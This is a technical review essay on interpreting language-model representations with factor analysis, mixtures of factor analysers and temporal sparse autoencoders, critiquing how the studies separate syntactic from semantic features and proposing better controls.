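Tang, Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2012), in *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers*, trace factor analysis to psychology, where researchers wanted to find the factor underlying several related measurements. If pupils with high scores in vocabulary also tend to have high scores in spelling and reading, a single verbal ability might account for all three. The model is

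$$x = Wz + \varepsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Psi)$$

Here $x$ is an observed vector, with the average already subtracted. The columns of $W$ are the factors, which statisticians call loadings, and $z$ contains their activations, which follow a standard bell curve and can be negative. The matrix $\Psi$ is diagonal, so each coordinate has its own independent noise, which standard principal component analysis does not model. The covariance of $x$ is

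$$C = WW^{\top} + \Psi$$

Any correlation between two coordinates must therefore come from $W$.

Suppose that there are three coordinates and two loadings, (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). Turning the pair by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 1.41, 0) and (−1.41, 1.41, 0). Both pairs produce

$$WW^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

so they predict the same covariance, and the model fits any data equally well with either. Only the activations differ. The best estimate of the activations for a given $x$ is

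$$\hat{z} = (I + W^{\top}\Psi^{-1}W)^{-1}\, W^{\top}\Psi^{-1} x$$

If every noise variance is 1, the vector (5, 2.5, 1) has activations (2, 1) with the first pair and (2.12, −0.71) with the second. In both cases $W\hat{z}$ is (4, 2, 0). Factor analysis can therefore locate a vector within a plane, but it can't determine which axes of the plane are real.

This matters when someone labels a loading. If the first loading separates capitalised words from lower-case ones and the second separates sport from politics, then after the rotation one loading runs from lower-case politics to capitalised sport, and the other from capitalised politics to lower-case sport. A reader could sensibly describe all four ends and would have no reason to suspect that a different pair fits equally well.

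The ambiguity arises because factor analysis assumes bell-shaped activations, for which only the covariance matters. Real activations can have other shapes, as Tang and colleagues found, so factor analysis can miss information about the axes. Sparse coding, which Yun and colleagues used on BERT, selects particular axes by penalising large activations.

### A centre and ten loadings for each region

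Ghahramani and Hinton (1996), in *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, extended the method by allowing a different factor model in each region of the space. In region $k$,

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z_k + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's centre and $W_k$ contains its loadings. The effect is to approximate a curved shape with many flat pieces.

The regions overlap, so the model calculates how likely each one is to have produced a given representation:

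$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, C_j)}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the region's share of the data, and $\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)$ is the density of its bell curve at $x$. For example, if one region has a share of 0.02 and a density of 3, and the only other region with a non-negligible density at $x$ has a share of 0.01 and a density of 2, the first gets 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02), or 75%.

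Shafran and colleagues trained 12 such mixtures, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, at layers about one third and two thirds of the way up each model. They grouped 4 million representations with K-means to get starting centres. They then used gradient descent to adjust the centres, loadings and noise values so that 100 million representations from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, were as probable as possible under the mixture.

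Every region has ten loadings, a number chosen as a practical compromise. Ghahramani and Beal's *Variational Inference for Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analysers* had described how to infer both the number of regions and the number of loadings in each from the data. With a fixed number, a region that varies in only three ways still gets ten loadings, and the extra seven have to fit something incidental.

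One region in Llama contains the token *National* in different contexts. When Shafran and colleagues moved a representation towards the region's centre, the most strongly promoted next tokens included *Association*, *Institute* and *Museum*. Adding one of the region's loadings promoted *League*, *Football* and *Hockey*, and adding another promoted *Commission*, *Committee* and *Congress*. In Gemma, a region for *developing* has separate loadings for developing symptoms, developing countries and drug development. These loadings clearly reflect context, mostly its subject matter.

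The loadings improve the fit. K-means centres alone gave 1.3 to 1.5 times the reconstruction error of a mixture of the same size, so the full model removes roughly a quarter to a third of that error. By Shafran and colleagues' own figures, mixtures sometimes had a lower error than SAEs, although they write that SAEs had a lower error in every setting. At the earlier Llama layer, even the smallest mixture had less than a quarter of the SAE's error, and at the later Gemma layer the largest mixture had a slightly lower error than the SAE.

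A more serious limitation for syntax is that each region has its own loadings. Suppose one region contains *dog* and *dogs*, another contains *car* and *cars*, and each has a direction that separates singular from plural. The mixture does not link the two directions, even if they are parallel. Shafran and colleagues make a similar criticism of SAEs, which can split one concept across several features with no built-in relation between them. The deeper model that Tang and colleagues developed partly remedies this, because smaller regions inside a larger one share its loadings.

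Shafran and colleagues compared the themes of neighbouring regions, but not their loadings. For 670 regions in the 8,000-region mixtures, they had a language model judge whether each of the three nearest regions shared its theme. At least one did for 61% of the regions, at least two for 36% and all three for 20%. They give no figure for three regions chosen at random. Measuring the angles between the number directions of many noun regions would test more directly whether they share a factor for number.

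### Labelling the regions and their loadings

For the labelling study, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, read 25 contexts that had a high probability under a given region. It labelled the region narrow if they shared a token or repeated the same phrase or structure, and broad if they covered several subtypes of one theme. It then looked at each loading's 12 highest and 12 lowest contexts and labelled the two ends separately as semantic or syntactic, since the sign of a loading is arbitrary too. (Shafran and colleagues give the sample as 250 regions from every mixture and also as 600 in total. Twelve mixtures would give 3,000.)

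The study had four main results:

- Narrow regions had a larger share of syntactic loadings than broad ones, in both models and at every size.
- In Gemma, narrow regions became more common as the number of regions grew.
- Llama's regions stayed mostly broad, even with 32,000 of them.
- Semantic loadings also became more common as the number of regions grew.

The last result may seem surprising, since narrow regions also became more common. One possible explanation is that a small mixture has to put *The*, *the* and *THE* in one region, where letter case becomes a loading. A large mixture can give each form its own region, within which mainly the context varies. If so, the share of syntactic loadings depends as much on how finely the analyst divided the space as on the model.

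The labels for regions are reliable, at least on the small sample that people checked, where three annotators and GPT-5-mini agreed perfectly on 29 regions. The labels for loadings are much less reliable. On 58 loadings, the human annotators, who were graduate and doctoral students in language processing, had an average kappa of only 0.29 with each other, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5-mini agreed with them somewhat better, at 0.44, so it is a reasonable substitute for a human annotator, but people often disagree about which patterns are syntactic. Random labeling errors would tend to shrink any difference between narrow and broad regions, so the real difference could be larger than the reported one, but systematic errors could create a difference that isn't there.

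The annotators' instructions make systematic errors likely. They define a syntactic or stylistic pattern as one that depends on how the text is written, such as opening quotation marks, sentence-initial tokens, citations, capitalisation or repeated templates. Annotators imagine paraphrasing the sentence, then label the pattern semantic if the paraphrase would still belong with the other sentences and syntactic otherwise.

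This test correctly classifies a relative clause as syntactic, because a paraphrase can easily remove it. But paraphrasing "The keys are on the table" as "The keys are lying on the table" keeps the plural subject, so the test could count a factor for plural subjects as semantic. It would also count a recurring phrase such as *in order to* as syntactic, because a paraphrase can replace it, although the pattern may be purely lexical. Narrow regions consist of repeated words and phrases, so this second error could inflate their share of syntactic loadings.

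Shafran and colleagues state that a region's subspace is meaningful but its individual loadings are not, yet the labelling study classifies individual loadings. They report that annotators rarely chose "no pattern", but this is weak evidence that individual loadings are meaningful, since Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in most lists from random directions. A suitable control would be to rotate each region's loadings at random and label them again. If the proportions of labels stayed the same, the finding about narrow regions would describe their subspaces and would not depend on the choice of axes.

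Annotated sentences would allow a better test of syntax. In a region for *in*, for example, a researcher could label whether each phrase modifies a noun, as in "the letter in the drawer", or a verb, as in "she slept in the car", and then train an ordinary linear probe on all ten activations to predict the label. Rotating the loadings would not change the probe's predictions, so the result would not depend on the choice of axes.

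### Comparing interpretability with sparse autoencoders

Shafran and colleagues also report that their decomposition is far easier to interpret than an SAE's. They write each approximated representation as a sum of parts $v_i$ and measure

$$\text{interpretability fraction} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \lVert v_i \rVert}{\sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert}$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of parts that a judge found interpretable. The mixtures averaged 0.96 and the SAEs 0.29, with 50 representations for each method. However, the judges used different criteria for the two methods, so the gap is not a like-for-like comparison.

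A mixture has two parts, the centre and the local offset $W_k\hat{z}_k$. For the offset, graduate students looked at the ten contexts nearest to the token within its region and the ten farthest away. They counted the offset as interpretable if the token and the near contexts shared a clear concept that was absent or much weaker in the far ones. For an SAE, a language model compared the token's context with a description of each active feature from Neuronpedia, a public website of such descriptions, and counted the feature as interpretable if its description was related to the context.

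The first test is probably easier to pass, because its examples are chosen for their closeness to the token and the annotator can settle on any concept that fits them. A feature's description, by contrast, already exists and is usually based on the texts where the feature is most active. If the feature is only weakly active on the token, the description may fit poorly even though the feature tracks something real.

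The weighting also favours the mixture. If the centre has a length of 90 and the offset a length of 30, the fraction would be 0.75 even if nobody could interpret the offset. A region's centre also includes whatever all representations have in common. An SAE can store this shared part in its constant bias term, which is left out of the SAE's score.

Shafran and colleagues could make the comparison fairer by applying the first test to both methods. For the SAE, they would find the contexts whose SAE activations are most and least similar to the token's. They could also repeat the test with ten random directions in place of a region's loadings, as a baseline for the mixture's score.

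### Interventions on entities, answer positions and topics

The localization tests are stronger evidence that the model uses the regions, because they involve changing its representations. They consist of four tasks from an existing benchmark. Three concern an entity's continent, country and language, and the fourth concerns the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. In each task, a supervised procedure selects the parts of the decomposition that best match the target property, and the test is whether changing those parts changes the model's answer as expected.

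| Task | Model | Principal components | SAE | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Gemma | 70.0% | 71.7% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| | Llama | 74.0% | 70.6% | 81.6% | 81.1% |
| Country | Gemma | 53.0% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 67.7% |
| | Llama | 54.0% | 57.6% | 62.8% | 64.1% |
| Language | Gemma | 56.0% | 58.9% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| | Llama | 57.0% | 56.8% | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Answer position | Gemma | 77.9% | 64.9% | 80.2% | 92.0% |
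| | Llama | 74.3% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 91.7% |

DAS is a supervised method that trains its directions on the interventions. The mixtures beat the SAEs on every task. However, Shafran and colleagues trained new, much smaller mixtures on the benchmark's own examples for this test, and they took the SAE scores from earlier work on large SAEs.

In Gemma, the centres alone were enough for the entity tasks, but accuracy on answer position fell from 80% to 39% without the loadings, so some of the information the model uses lies inside the regions. It is less clear whether the regions themselves are necessary. A single factor analysis for the whole space, with as many loadings as one region, matched the mixture on the entity tasks but scored only about 35% on answer position. Shafran and colleagues take this as support for local factors, but the single factor analysis may have done badly because it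 had too few loadings. Principal component analysis, which also uses one set of directions everywhere, scored 78% in Gemma and scored higher than the mixture in Llama.

For steering, Shafran and colleagues moved the last token's representation towards a region's centre:

$$x' = (1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha\mu_k$$

GPT-4o-mini rated continuations of the prompt "I think that", generated with several values of $\alpha$, from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they matched the region's description. The mixtures' median combined score was roughly twice that of SAE features in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at Llama's earlier layer. The mixtures did better mainly at matching the description, and their fluency was slightly lower on average. Absolute scores were low. In a preliminary test on one Gemma layer, the largest mixture averaged 0.24 and the SAE averaged 0.195. Prompting the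 model to discuss the concept worked better than either method.

None of these tasks tests syntax. Subject-verb agreement would be a natural next step, because the whole local offset can be exchanged without choosing any axes. A researcher could take the representation of *cabinet* in "The key to the cabinet" and replace its local offset with the one from "The keys to the cabinet". If both representations belong to the same region and the model switches from *is* to *are*, that region's subspace contains the subject's number in a form the model uses. Repeating this with *car*, *window* and other nouns would show how many regions have such a direction, and the angles between the directions would show whether they are one shared factor.

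### Temporal sparse autoencoders

Another way to separate syntax from meaning is to look at how quickly a feature's activation changes from token to token. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue that a passage's topic, such as plant biology, persists for many tokens, whereas a property such as "plural noun" or "capitalised first word" belongs to single tokens. Ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) ignore the order of tokens, and many of their features track superficial patterns. In one public SAE, Bhalla and colleagues list nearly 60 features that activate specifically on the word *the*.

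A temporal SAE divides its features into two sets. The first 20% are high-level features, which should capture meaning, and the remaining 80% are low-level features. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the high-level features must reconstruct the representation on their own, and all the features must reconstruct it together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t^{\text{high}} \rVert^2 + \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t^{\text{all}} \rVert^2$$

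The new part is a contrastive loss that applies only to the high-level activations $z$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log \frac{e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}}{\sum_j e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(j)})}} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} \log \frac{e^{s(z_t^{(j)},\, z_{t-1}^{(j)})}}{\sum_i e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(j)})}}$$

Each batch contains $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens, and $s$ is cosine similarity. The first sum is small when a token's high-level activations are more similar to those of the token before it than to those of the previous tokens in other pairs. The second sum makes the same comparison starting from the previous token. With two pairs, a token whose similarity is 0.8 to its own previous token and 0.1 to the other pair's previous token has a value of 0.40 in the first sum. If the high-level features were constant, both similarities would be 1 and the value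 would rise to 0.69, so the SAE can't minimize this loss by making its features useless.

Bhalla and colleagues trained temporal SAEs with about 16,000 features on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The high-level and low-level features came to behave differently. On a measure of how abruptly activations change, the high-level features in Gemma scored 0.10 and the low-level ones 0.15. An ordinary Matryoshka SAE showed the opposite pattern, with 0.15 for its first set of features and 0.12 for its second.

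They also trained probes on the activations for exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used the exam subject as the semantic label and the individual question as the context label. For syntax, they used the part of speech that spaCy, a standard language-processing library, assigned to each token. The temporal SAEs did clearly better than ordinary SAEs on subject and question, with little or no loss on part of speech.

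The separation is incomplete, however. Bhalla and colleagues probed the two sets separately and found more information about subject and question in the high-level features, but equal information about part of speech in both sets. They attribute the equal split to the Matryoshka setup. This is plausible because the high-level features have to reconstruct each token's representation on their own, and doing that well requires information about the particular token, including whether it is a noun or a verb.

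When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier one in the same text instead of its immediate neighbour, question accuracy in Pythia rose by 0.11 and part-of-speech accuracy fell by 0.10. Giving the high-level features half of the dictionary had a similar effect. Pushing features to stay constant therefore removes some information about individual tokens, as intended.

Part of speech is a narrow test of syntax. Most words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a feature that only identifies the word will often predict the right label. An untrained model would be a useful control. Bhalla and colleagues are also loose about what counts as a low-level feature. Their examples of syntax and local features that users might want to control include vowel sounds and closing brackets.

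A more serious problem is that some grammatical information changes slowly. In "The keys to the old wooden cabinet are", the model has to retain the subject's plural number across the five tokens between *keys* and *are*. Solinsky and Pakhomov's feature 429 was active throughout the relative clause after a plural subject, so a temporal SAE might well place such a feature among its high-level, "semantic" features. The paraphrase test from the labelling study has different weaknesses. The table shows how each method would probably classify five properties.

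| Property | Paraphrase test | Temporal SAE | Grammatical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | semantic | high-level | no |
| Capital letter | syntactic | low-level | no |
| Part of speech | usually syntactic | low-level | yes |
| Being inside a relative clause | syntactic | high-level | yes |
| Number of a subject still waiting for its verb | semantic | high-level | yes |

The last row describes the property a model needs for agreement, and neither method would classify it as syntactic. Training a temporal SAE on Pythia-70M and looking for a counterpart of feature 429 would show whether this happens in practice. If the counterpart were among the high-level features, the division into fast and slow would still be useful, but "syntactic" and "semantic" would be the wrong names for it.
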